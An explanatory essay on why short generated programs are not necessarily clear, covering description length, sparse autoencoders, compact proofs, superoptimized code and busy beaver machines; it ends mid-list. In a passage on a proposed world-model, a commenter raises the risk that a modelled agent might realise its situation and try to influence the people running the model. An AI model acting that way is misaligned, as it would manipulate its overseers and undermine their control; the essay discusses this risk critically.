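# Human understanding of automatically generated programs: why short is not the same as clear, and how to audit explanations

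## What do description length and understanding mean?

An automatically generated program is code that no person wrote. Some come from a search, in which a computer tries many candidate programs and keeps one that fits a set of examples. MIPlain, the learning system in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), works this way and learns a logic program for playing noughts and crosses as the player who moves first. Language models write others, as when a developer asks a chatbot for a function that recognises leap years. Researchers can also extract a program from a neural network by isolating the part that performs one task and writing it down as a small wiring diagram, or "circuit". In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most of their connections held at zero, then pruned each model down to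 the part needed for a given task.

A generated program can be short and correct and still leave its readers unable to predict its behavior, change it or check it. People easily confuse a program's length with how well readers understand it. A computer can count the length, but we can only judge understanding by what readers can do with the program.

### Counting the bits

Data with a regular pattern can be described briefly. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. One repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line loop can print it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly a print command followed by the string itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov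 and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Kolmogorov complexity is a theoretical ideal, because no program can find the shortest program for every string.

Practical work relies on the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) recounts. Its users give up general-purpose languages and count bits in a restricted language, where they can compute the shortest description. In the simplest version, the two-part code, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

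L(H) + L(D|H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. L(D|H) is the number of bits needed to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis, so if the hypothesis fits well, only its errors need to be recorded. If H assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), and data with a high probability under H take few bits. A more elaborate hypothesis increases L(H) and usually decreases L(D|H).

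For example, suppose a changing room has 64 lockers, numbered 0 to 63, and a program must output whether each one is open to visitors. Visitors get the even lockers and staff get the odd ones, with two exceptions: locker 10 has a broken lock, and visitors may use locker 37 instead. The programming language has two ways to encode the answers, and one bit marks which one the program uses. The first is a lookup table, which takes one bit per locker. The second is a rule, "open if n leaves remainder r when divided by m", followed by a list of lockers for which the program must reverse the rule's answer. The rule takes three bits for m (1 to 8) and three for r (0 to 7), and the list takes six bits for its length and six for each locker on it.

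| Program | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every locker is open (m = 1, r = 0) | 7 | 6 + 32 × 6 = 198 | 205 |
| Even lockers are open; reverse 10 and 37 (m = 2, r = 0) | 7 | 6 + 2 × 6 = 18 | 25 |
| Lookup table | 65 | 0 | 65 |

The rule with two exceptions is 40 bits shorter than the table. Each further exception adds six bits, so the rule is still shorter than the table with eight exceptions (61 bits) but longer with nine (67). The total is the same whether the exceptions count as part of the program or as data that the program fails to predict.

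### The language sets the price

All of these totals depend on the language. For general-purpose languages there is a partial guarantee, the invariance theorem. Write K_A(D) for the length of the shortest program that prints D in language A. Then for any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string D,

|K_A(D) − K_B(D)| ≤ c

The constant c does not depend on D, because a programmer can write an interpreter for B in A once and put it in front of any B program. The constant is roughly the length of that interpreter. An interpreter of some thousands of bits is negligible next to a string of a billion bits, but it is far longer than a program of 25 bits. Grünwald warns that on small samples the theorem gives little guidance, and that the winning hypothesis may then depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax.

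The locker language shows how arbitrary this can get. If the open lockers are the 18 with prime numbers, the best remainder rule (remainder 5 on division by 6) needs ten exceptions and takes 73 bits, so the 65-bit lookup table is shorter. But the language has spare codes. No number leaves remainder 7 on division by 1, so a designer can let that code mean "n is prime". The same 64 answers then take 13 bits, and no total in the table above goes up. The shorter description doesn't help a reader who has never heard of primes. The locker language is far too weak for the theorem to cover it, but the designer of a general-purpose language can do the same thing with any built-in function, and c matters for programs short enough for a person to read.

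### What a reader can do

Calculating description length does not involve a reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie understanding closely to compression, but concede that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file.

The easiest way to account for the reader is to ask people whether they understand. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reviewed 54 studies that compared ways of writing code, and found that 30 collected opinions and nine of those relied on opinions alone. But people can wrongly believe they understand a program. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, treats an experiment as a challenge in which anyone who claims to understand must prove it on a task, so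 the choice of task in effect defines comprehension. For generated programs, four tasks make a reasonable definition.

- Predict an output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this forward simulation: a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the system's output, whether or not that output is correct. For locker 37 the answer is "open".
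- Predict the effect of a change. If someone deletes 37 from the list, locker 37 closes. Changes to the input also count, under the name counterfactual simulation, though usage varies. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version people work out what must change to produce a desired output; in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) they predict the output for an altered input.
- Edit the program for a new purpose. Say visitors and staff swap lockers. Changing r from 0 to 1 opens the odd lockers, but the list reverses whatever the rule gives, so the edit also opens locker 10 with its broken lock. A reader who understands the program sees this before running it.
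- Find a planted fault. Suppose someone types 38 for 37. The program still runs, and only a reader who knows what it is for can see that anything is wrong. Feitelson separates such faults from syntax errors and the like, which people can find by scanning the code superficially.

Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. A reader can work out what a program prints by stepping through it one instruction at a time, which Feitelson ranks below comprehension. To test comprehension, he would take the code away before asking about the output. Researchers have also used some tasks much more than others. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) counts 26 studies in which people determined a program's output and lists seven in which they looked for a bug.

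All four abilities also depend on who is reading. Feitelson gives the example of an 11-line function that counts the 1s in a block of memory, which is short but impenetrable to anyone who does not know bitwise operations. In 2018, Muggleton and colleagues proposed definitions that take the reader into account, which *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) sets out. The comprehensibility C(S, P) of a program P for a human population S is the mean accuracy with which people from S use P to classify new cases drawn at random from its domain, after studying P briefly and without looking at it again. The inspection time T(S, P) is the mean time they spend studying P beforehand. The textual complexity Sz(P) is a count of the predicate symbols, function symbols and variables in P. Textual complexity is the closest of these quantities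 to description length, and the only one that does not depend on S.

These definitions draw on a requirement that Donald Michie set in 1988. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), an "ultra-strong" learning system must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would from studying the data alone. This comparison adds a baseline, because a reader who could have guessed the rule from the examples has gained nothing from the program.

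The definition of understanding should also account for time. Experimenters can fix the time and count successes, or fix the task and measure how long it takes. If they do neither, a claim of understanding means almost nothing, because a patient reader with paper and no deadline can trace any program that halts.

### Legible and faithful

Legibility here means how well a given group of readers can do such tasks in a given time. Oliveira and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for visual matters such as spacing and indentation, and use "readability" for structure and meaning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, are much closer to the definition here. They use "legibility" for reasoning that is clear and easy to check, and they tested it on people with limited time.

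Faithfulness, a separate property, is how closely an explanation matches what the system computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the system give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match too. Suppose a small neural network has learned the locker answers and computes them by reading the last binary digit of the locker number and reversing the answer in two cases. Each explanation in this table gives the right answer for all 64 lockers.

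| | Matches the network's mechanism | Does not match it |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | "Even lockers are open; reverse 10 and 37" | A list of 64 answers, with the claim that the network looks each one up |
| Illegible | A print-out of the network's weights | A print-out of the weights of another network, which reaches the same answers by a different route |

Neither comparing outputs nor judging ease of reading can separate the left column from the right. The legible but unfaithful corner is the dangerous one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a fluent, persuasive explanation can miss the computations that produced an answer, and so hide a model's reliance on spurious correlations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the opposite corner, where a circuit is faithful but too large to understand. It also calls for coverage, meaning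 that an explanation should hold beyond the examples on which researchers found it. Someone who had checked only lockers 0 to 9 would have missed both exceptions.

Some definitions combine faithfulness and legibility. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if people or programs that see it get better at forecasting the model's answers to similar questions. The weight print-out fails this test when the observer is human, though nothing in it is false. The test suits anyone who wants explanations people can use, but you can't tell from a low score whether faithfulness or legibility is missing.

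Measures of an explanation's faithfulness can disagree even when no reader is involved. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out the parts of an input behind a model's decision. Sufficiency measures whether the model's score stays about the same when only the chosen words are kept. Comprehensiveness measures whether the score drops when those words are deleted. Suppose a film review contains two negative words, either of which is enough for the model to call the review negative. An explanation that names only one of them gets a perfect score on sufficiency and zero on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of the three measures they compare can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a faithfulness score means little unless its user names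 the measure and defends the choice.

### Mathematical and semantic descriptions

"Description" has two senses that matter for generated programs. *Sparsify* (Sharkey, 2024), a research agenda for taking neural networks apart, separates mathematical descriptions from semantic ones. A mathematical description breaks the network into unlabelled mathematical objects, such as neurons or directions in the space of its activations. A semantic description is a conceptual model of what those objects do. Each kind has its own accuracy and length. The network is the most accurate mathematical description of itself, but nobody would accept a list of its weights as an explanation. In the discussion below the agenda, Sharkey wrote that he preferred "description" to "explanation" because explanation implies understanding, which requires both a mathematical and a semantic description.

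The locker program shows what a mathematical description can leave out. "Even lockers are open; reverse 10 and 37" gets every answer right, but its 25 bits do not include the reason for the exceptions, which is that locker 37 is standing in for locker 10 while 10's lock is broken. Once a locksmith repairs the lock, both exceptions should be removed. A reader who has only the rule would remove 10 and leave 37 open.

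One commenter questioned how Sharkey measured length, arguing that the result seemed to depend heavily on which mathematical objects were allowed. The primes example raised the same problem. Sharkey replied that he too would like a more formal treatment but did not feel well placed to supply one. He has continued this line of work, and in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025) he discussed a method that splits up a network's parameters so as to minimise their "mechanistic description length". The 2024 agenda gave no formal reason to expect that shortening the mathematical description, by making fewer parts active at a time, would shorten the semantic one. Sharkey justified the approach by saying that it appeared to work and by citing what he called a vague assumption about the data.

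## Why expect the shortest program to be the clearest?

There is a more general argument than Sharkey's for expecting short programs to be clear, and it has three premises.

1. What there is to understand about a behaviour is its regularities. Someone who has the full record of a series of coin tosses has nothing further to understand about it.
2. A program much shorter than the data it reproduces must exploit regularities in the data.
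3. The regularities that a program exploits are written down in its text, so people who read the program will find them.

Counting supports the claim that short programs exploit regularities. There are 2^64 possible patterns of open and closed doors for 64 lockers, but fewer than 2^26 strings of at most 25 bits. So in any language, fewer than one pattern in 2^38 (about 275 billion) has a description as short as "even lockers are open; reverse 10 and 37". If we fix the language first, we are very unlikely to find a description that short by luck.

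In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, Chaitin (2002) argues that "comprehension is compression". He views a scientific theory as a program for calculating observations, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure complexity. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that whatever follows an extremely complex rule passes for irregular. If rules can be as long as we like, some rule will fit any data, so a law is only informative if it is shorter than the data it covers.

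Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, makes a similar proposal about understanding in general. On his account, to understand something is to have a compressed representation of it and to be able to generate the information one needs from that representation. So someone who had memorised the locker rule but could not work out the answer for locker 37 would have the compressed representation and still not understand. *Compressing Graphs* (2023) adds structure by modelling the content of understanding as a graph that can be compressed.

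Researchers who take neural networks apart have turned this argument into quantities they can calculate.

### Sparse autoencoders as a code

A language model turns each word or word fragment it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations. The small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) uses 768 numbers at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, ideally with one concept per feature. Researchers usually train it to keep few features active at a time, because human ratings of the features are expensive and can't steer the training directly. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) points out that the sparsest possible dictionary is a lookup table, with a separate entry for every input and only one feature active at a time.

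They propose to minimise description length instead. Imagine sending the activations to a friend, who must rebuild them to within an error ε. You send the feature values for each input and, once only, a decoder that turns features back into activations. The description length is the number of bits in both, as in the two-part code, and with enough data the decoder's share becomes negligible. The best autoencoder is the one with the shortest description among those whose error stays below ε. If L₀ features out of D are active, and each value takes B bits, the cost per input is at most about

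L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where log₂ D is the cost of saying which feature is meant. One published autoencoder for GPT-2 has 65 of 25,000 features active and needs 7 bits per value, which comes to 1,405 bits per word fragment. Sending the 768 activations directly takes 5,376. For the lookup table the paper gives 13,993 bits, but that figure appears to come from multiplying B by log₂ D where the formula adds them; adding gives about 2,006. The autoencoder still has the shortest code, though Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that the comparison is slightly unfair, since the autoencoder loses some information and its rivals lose none. The formula also leaves out the decoder, which for the lookup table would be astronomically large.

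The researchers trained autoencoders of many sizes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, until all had the same reconstruction error, then compared their description lengths. Wide, very sparse autoencoders learned features that looked like whole digits from the collection. Narrow ones with many active features learned small fragments and dots. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye, on a task where everyone knows in advance what sensible parts look like. They suggest description length as a cheaper substitute for human ratings, but did not check it against any.

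Description length can also help choose between sets of features where sparsity is misleading. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur in one input in ten. An autoencoder can learn one feature for each property, or it can learn three features for "A alone", "B alone" and "both". The three-way split is always sparser. But if A and B are independent, the two features take 0.94 bits per input and the three take 0.95, so the simpler pair has the shorter description. If nine out of ten inputs with A also have B, the three features take only 0.60 bits, and it makes sense to treat "both" as a separate feature.

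Ayonrinde and colleagues do not claim that a short code is enough. They add a requirement called independent additivity: the explanation of several features together must be roughly the sum of the explanations of each,

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a reader be able to understand each feature separately. Otherwise, the reader would have to learn how the features interact, and 25,000 features form over 312 million pairs. An ordinary autoencoder meets this requirement because its decoder adds the features up. A decoder that combined them in more complicated ways might produce a shorter code, but the requirement rules it out. The requirement is there to help the reader, and minimising bits would not have produced it.

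### Proofs as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of compression to proofs about a network. The researchers trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. For each model, the researchers then tried to prove that its accuracy was at least some figure b.

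The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million of them. It gives the exact accuracy but takes around 2^47 arithmetic operations. Reducing that number requires knowing how the model works. Gross and colleagues found that the model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. A proof can use this knowledge to skip most of the inputs, provided that it allows for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out.

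They measured the length of a proof by the operations needed to compute the bound. For understanding they used "unexplained dimensionality", the number of free parameters someone would still have to fill in to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. These are four of their 102 strategies:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
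|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 0.999 | 2^30 |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 0.953 | 2^14 |
| Group small numbers and assume the worst within each group | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| As above, with attention reduced mainly to "larger gets more" | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |

Shorter proofs about a model use more understanding of it and give weaker guarantees. Length and understanding are only loosely linked among the shortest proofs, where the last one leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the one before it but takes about twice as many operations. How much weaker a short proof's guarantee is depends on how faithful the explanation is. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger when the rule "larger inputs get more attention" described the model's attention more completely.

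*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to score explanations of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity. The compression argument requires that short proofs give understanding, but the work on compact proofs mostly shows that understanding helps people write short proofs. Gross and colleagues first worked out how one of the models computed its answer, then used what they knew to shorten the proofs. They do give an example of a proof adding to understanding. In some proofs, treating one path through the model as if it ignored the last number hardly weakened the guarantee, which shows that the path barely depends on that number. But they also report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Even a "short" proof here takes about two million operations, which a computer checks without anyone reading them.

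Gross and colleagues ran into a problem that bears on the claim that regularities are all there is to understand. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and they tried to simplify each one separately, which left a small error in each. In the worst case these errors reinforce one another, so the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the guarantee was worthless. They speculate that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, some facts about why a network works have no compact explanation.

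### Counting the reader's share

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, put the reader into the formula. They describe a model as a wiring diagram together with the function that each part computes, using category theory, the mathematics of how things compose. An explanation attaches a meaning to each part. It must agree with what the part does, and it must be detailed enough to rebuild the part to within a chosen error. The description length then has three components:

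L = L(wiring) + L(parts) + L(interpretation)

The representation cost covers the parts and the connections between them, and a computer can calculate it. The interpretation cost is the effort needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has, and it varies from reader to reader.

Suppose someone restructures the model so that it computes the same thing with a lower representation cost. Gauderis and colleagues show that the total falls or stays the same if and only if the saving on representation is at least as large as any increase in interpretation cost. They call this the parsimony criterion. In the example of the prime-numbered lockers, replacing the 65-bit table with the 13-bit program "n is prime" saves 52 bits. For a reader who knows about primes, nearly all of that is a net saving. A reader who doesn't would also need a definition of a prime, and the total rises because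 no definition fits in 52 bits, which is about six letters of text.

Gauderis and colleagues say that a concise description is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret, and that breaking a model into ever simpler parts can leave too many connections between them to follow. They still think that compression and clarity usually go together because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue, the regularities that a capable model uses may well be ones that people can understand. They treat this as a conjecture, and suggest making the link hold by design, by assigning shorter codes to the kinds of structure that people find easy. If the code ranks structures in the same order as human readers would, shortening the representation is guaranteed to make it easier to understand.

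That guarantee is sound, but choosing the code becomes the hard part. Anyone who could write down such a code would already know which programs people find clear. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how hard people find programs to interpret. It also acknowledges that standard complexity measures assume unlimited computing capacity, which is a poor model of a human being.

### A readable model of the world

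Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, takes the compression argument furthest. He doubts that researchers will work out how to align advanced AI in time, and proposes building a different tool, a "world-model" that describes how the world works in symbols people can read. Reading it should be like getting to know a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. He expects to build it by compressing a large and varied body of data.

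Ruthenis starts from how people understand complicated things, such as an economy or a living body. We break the thing into parts, understand those, and then understand the whole in terms of its parts. Each step is simple enough for working memory, given the steps before it. Ruthenis infers that the world has this layered structure. He adds that the layered description is the shortest, because whatever several parts have in common is stated once, at the level above. A strong enough compressor should therefore find it.

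The compressor might still write its results in a language that nobody can read. To prevent this, Ruthenis would measure length in a language people know, such as Python. If an unfamiliar notation is more compact, the compressor has to define it in Python first, and the definition counts towards the total length. A neural network would be a long definition, since every parameter counts. He expects the shortest definition to be a chain of small steps, which a reader could follow from familiar terms to unfamiliar ones.

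This is a good reason to choose the language with care, but Ruthenis relies too heavily on the invariance theorem when he argues that translation into a readable language adds only a fixed amount of computation. The theorem is about program length and sets no limit on the time needed to find a translation. And putting an interpreter in front of a program does not make the program easier to read. Ruthenis also concedes that he expects "code-golfing", tricks that make code as short as possible at the expense of clarity, and hopes to deal with it by practical adjustments. But a search for the shortest program rewards exactly those tricks.

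Ruthenis invited criticism and offered small payments for objections that changed his mind. Several came in the comments.

- A world-model needs an agent behind it. There are endless facts to learn, even about wrinkled shirts, and only something with goals can decide which are worth knowing. Ruthenis replied that people can choose the data, and that a good model stores reusable parts which its human operator can combine as needed.
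- The plan amounts to solving program induction, the problem of finding programs that fit examples. Ruthenis answered that a problem can be far easier with another field's tools, as fast travel became easy through cars and not through breeding better horses. The commenter was unconvinced, because researchers in program induction have used neural networks and hierarchical representations for years, and asked what he had that they lacked. Ruthenis welcomed the question but chose to answer in private.
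- Compressing the world means modelling the agents in it, and a modelled agent might realise this and try to influence the people running the model. Ruthenis agreed that this was one of the main dangers. He suggested leaving agents out of the data where possible and representing the rest only in the abstract. The commenter doubted that anyone could remove them, since agents have left their mark on nearly everything we observe.
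- A theorem by Shane Legg (2006) implies that more powerful predictors must be more complex, so a model can't be both powerful and easy to interpret. Ruthenis replied that complex need not mean tangled. Wikipedia is far too large for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they can find the article they want.

The reply about Wikipedia is convincing. If readers can manage a very long text because it is well organised, then the benefit credited to shortness in the compression argument comes from organisation. Ruthenis believes the shortest description will also be well organised, but nobody has built the system that would test this, and by his own account there are little more than preliminary ideas for one of its three main subproblems.

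### Few rules, few algorithms

Shalizi (2010), in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, attributes learning theory's apparent independent support for short programs to their small number rather than their simplicity. Shalizi accepts the theorem that a short rule that classifies a large sample correctly will very probably do well on new cases too. A rule with a true error rate of at least q gets n random examples right with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ. With N rules to choose from, the chance that any such bad rule passes is at most N(1 − q)ⁿ. This bound depends on the number of rules but not on their length.

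Shalizi numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than n. For n = 1,000 that leaves 168 rules, most of them enormous programs. The chance that any of them has an error rate of 1% or more and still gets all 1,000 examples right is at most 168 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.7%. These rules do have short descriptions, since "m = 7" identifies one of them, but Shalizi notes that an equally sparse random set of rules would work just as well. Once the set is fixed, a language designer can give each of its 168 rules an 8-bit code, so that even an enormous program counts as short.

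The locker calculation still holds, because a description from a small set fixed in advance is good evidence of a regularity. But Shalizi's argument removes the special status of simple rules. A complicated rule from an equally small set would be equally good evidence, though it would not help readers understand the regularity. A program's success on new cases is therefore no sign that people will find it clear.

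Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, asks how many programs have a short description at all. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges are labelled with operations. A program implements the algorithm if one can build it by putting a piece of code in place of each label. A program P has an "f-succinct" algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

where f is a function that grows more slowly than program size, such as the square root. Seiller states that the proportion of programs of size n with an f-succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows, and that this follows at once from counting. For programs of 10,000 bits and f the square root, there are fewer than 2^101 descriptions of at most 100 bits, to cover 2^10,000 programs.

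The count works only if a fixed procedure turns each algorithm into a program. Seiller mentions such a procedure when he relates his definition to Kolmogorov complexity, but the definition doesn't require one. Without it, every program would implement an algorithm whose only step is "run the whole program", so every large program would have a succinct algorithm.

With that condition the result is correct, and it means that not every large program contains a clear, compact algorithm. It supports much weaker conclusions about the programs people care about, because nobody picks those at random. Almost no pattern of open lockers has a 25-bit description, but the one in the changing room does because someone assigned the lockers by a rule. Similarly, training selects networks that perform a task. Seiller limits the conclusion to "generic" settings of a network's parameters and hopes that researchers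 can recover succinct algorithms from training data. He also calls having a succinct algorithm a strong form of explainability, which assumes that people could read the algorithm once they had it.

Chaitin gives a reason to doubt that the shortest program is the clearest. He writes that even if the laws of physics are simple, working out from them how the world behaves may be hard or slow, because it may take a long chain of deductions to get from the laws to what we experience. Chaitin accepts this because he wants the smallest program, however long it takes to run, but a long chain of deductions would be a problem for a reader who has ten minutes to predict what a program will do.

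## How can a short program be hard to understand?

A long chain of deductions is only one thing that can make a short program hard for people. Other obstacles appear in programs of four lines. For example, the sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. In the programming language C it takes two comparisons:

```
if (x > 0) return 1;
else if (x < 0) return -1;
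else return 0;
```

In 1987, Massalin, in *Superoptimizer*, described a search for the shortest program that computes a given function on a given processor. The search tries every single machine instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, and stops at the first sequence that gives the right answers on a set of test inputs. A C compiler turned the sign function into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020. According to Massalin, most programmers working by hand would use eight, and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found four:

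```
add.l  d0,d0     add d0 to itself
subx.l d1,d1     subtract (d1 + carry) from d1
negx.l d0        replace d0 with 0 - d0 - carry
addx.l d1,d1     add (d1 + carry) to d1
```

The input x starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1, both storage cells in the processor. The carry is a bit that is set when an addition overflows on the left or a subtraction has to borrow. Negative numbers begin with a 1 in binary, so doubling a negative number pushes that 1 into the carry. The program runs as follows.

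| After | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| add.l d0,d0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| subx.l d1,d1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| negx.l d0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 |
| addx.l d1,d1 | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

The program gives the right answers but is hard to change. Suppose we want small readings, from −3 to 3, to count as zero. In the C version, we replace the two zeros in the comparisons with 3 and −3. The short version has no comparisons to edit. The effect of a change is also hard to predict. If we swap the second and third instructions, the program returns −1 for 5 as well as for −5, even though the two instructions work on different registers and look independent.

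Massalin calls the logic "really convoluted" and explains it step by step, but gets one step slightly wrong by saying that negx sets the carry if and only if d0 was nonzero. For the most negative 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, doubling leaves zero in d0, but negx sets the carry anyway because it also subtracts the incoming carry. The program still returns −1, for a reason Massalin leaves out. Massalin had replaced a slow logical check of each program with test inputs and inspection by hand, and the inputs listed for the sign function all lie between −1,024 and 1,024.

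### What the short text leaves out

Short programs often use one value for several purposes. Massalin's program for the larger of two unsigned numbers, X and Y, also has four instructions. With X = 3 and Y = 8, the first computes X − Y = −5 and sets the carry to 1. The second uses the carry to fill a spare register with 1s, and the third combines that register with the −5 to give −1. The fourth adds Y and the carry, giving −1 + 8 + 1 = 8. If X is larger, the carry is 0, the spare register holds only 0s, and adding Y to X − Y gives back X. The carry first selects which number to return and then supplies the 1 that cancels the −1. Readers who have found the first use have no particular reason to look for a second.

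Shortening a program also removes redundancy, and readers need some redundancy to notice mistakes. The 25-bit locker program lists lockers 10 and 37 as exceptions without giving their answers, because the answers follow from the rule. Adding one bit to each exception would let us write "10 closed, 37 open", though a search for the shortest program would remove those two bits. With the bits included, if someone types 38 for 37, the entry "38 open" looks suspicious because the rule already opens every even locker. The longer version also makes it safer to swap visitors and staff, since locker 10 stays closed whatever the rule gives.

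In a short generated program, intermediate results usually have no names. Some computers store decimal numbers with four bits per digit, and the longest program in Massalin's paper converts eight such digits to ordinary binary. Halfway through, each half of the register holds two numbers from 0 to 99, a and b, in the form 256a + b. To turn this into 100a + b, the program subtracts 128a, subtracts 32a and adds 4a, which works because 256 − 128 − 32 + 4 = 100. Massalin gives the purpose of this passage but not the arithmetic, and the three amounts pass through the same register, d1. A programmer would probably have written "100 * high + low". Later the program multiplies by 55,536, with no note in the text that this is 65,536 − 10,000. Experiments have measured what readers lose when names are missing, though in more ordinary code.

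A program may also be short only because its language has powerful primitives. On Intel's 8086 processor, the sign function takes three instructions because one of them, cwd, copies the sign of a number into every bit of a second register. In a language with a built-in sign function, it takes one word. On the Western Electric WE32000, which has no instruction for adding with a carry, every program that Massalin tried was longer than on the 68020. As with the prime-numbered lockers, a reader who doesn't know the primitive gains little from the shorter version, because they have to look up cwd to follow the three instructions.

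### Easy to read, hard to run

Some programs are easy to read but hard to understand, because the difficulty is in what happens when they run. The clearest examples are small Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. For each state and each symbol the machine can read, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked for the largest number of steps a machine with n states and two symbols can take before halting, starting from a tape of zeros. This maximum is the Busy Beaver value for n.

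Here are two machines in full. "1RB" means "write 1, move right, go to state B".

| State | Five-state champion, reading 0 | reading 1 | Antihydra, reading 0 | reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LC | 1RB | 1RA |
| B | 1RC | 1RB | 0LC | 1LE |
| C | 1RD | 0LE | 1LD | 1LC |
| D | 1LA | 1LD | 1LA | 0LB |
| E | halt | 0LA | 1LF | 1RE |
| F | – | – | halt | 0RA |

There are 21^10 possible five-state tables, so 44 bits are enough to specify one. Six-state tables take 56 bits, about seven letters of text.

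The five-state busy beaver champion halts after 47,176,870 steps. A reader can easily carry out any one step but learns almost nothing from it. Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, describes a more useful version, which the mathematician Pascal Michel proved equivalent in 1993. It starts with x = 0 and repeatedly applies a rule that depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the machine halts. The sequence runs 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114 and eventually reaches 12,284, the fifteenth number and the first with remainder 2. One number in three has that remainder, so a reader might guess that the machine would stop after about three numbers. Even with this clearer version, the practical way to find out when it halts is to work through the sequence.

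To show that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting, researchers had to determine what all the others do. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report a proof covering 181,385,789 machines, the number left from nearly 17 trillion after removing duplicates and ignoring rules that a machine never reaches. They wrote "deciders", algorithms that can each determine whether a large family of machines halts. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The proof that another, Skelet #17, never halts takes almost 7,000 lines.

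The proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, verified the whole argument. Anyone who trusts Coq can be certain that Skelet #17 runs forever after reading only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the main theorem, even if they don't understand what the machine does. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a contributor translated most of the proof into another proof assistant, Lean, in July 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and the last two machines were finished by 25 July.

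Antihydra has one more state, and nobody knows whether it halts. Its behaviour also has a short, readable version:

1. Start with h = 8 and a counter c = 0.
2. If h is even, add 2 to c. If h is odd, subtract 1.
3. If c is −1, halt. Otherwise add half of h to h, rounding the half down, and go back to step 2.

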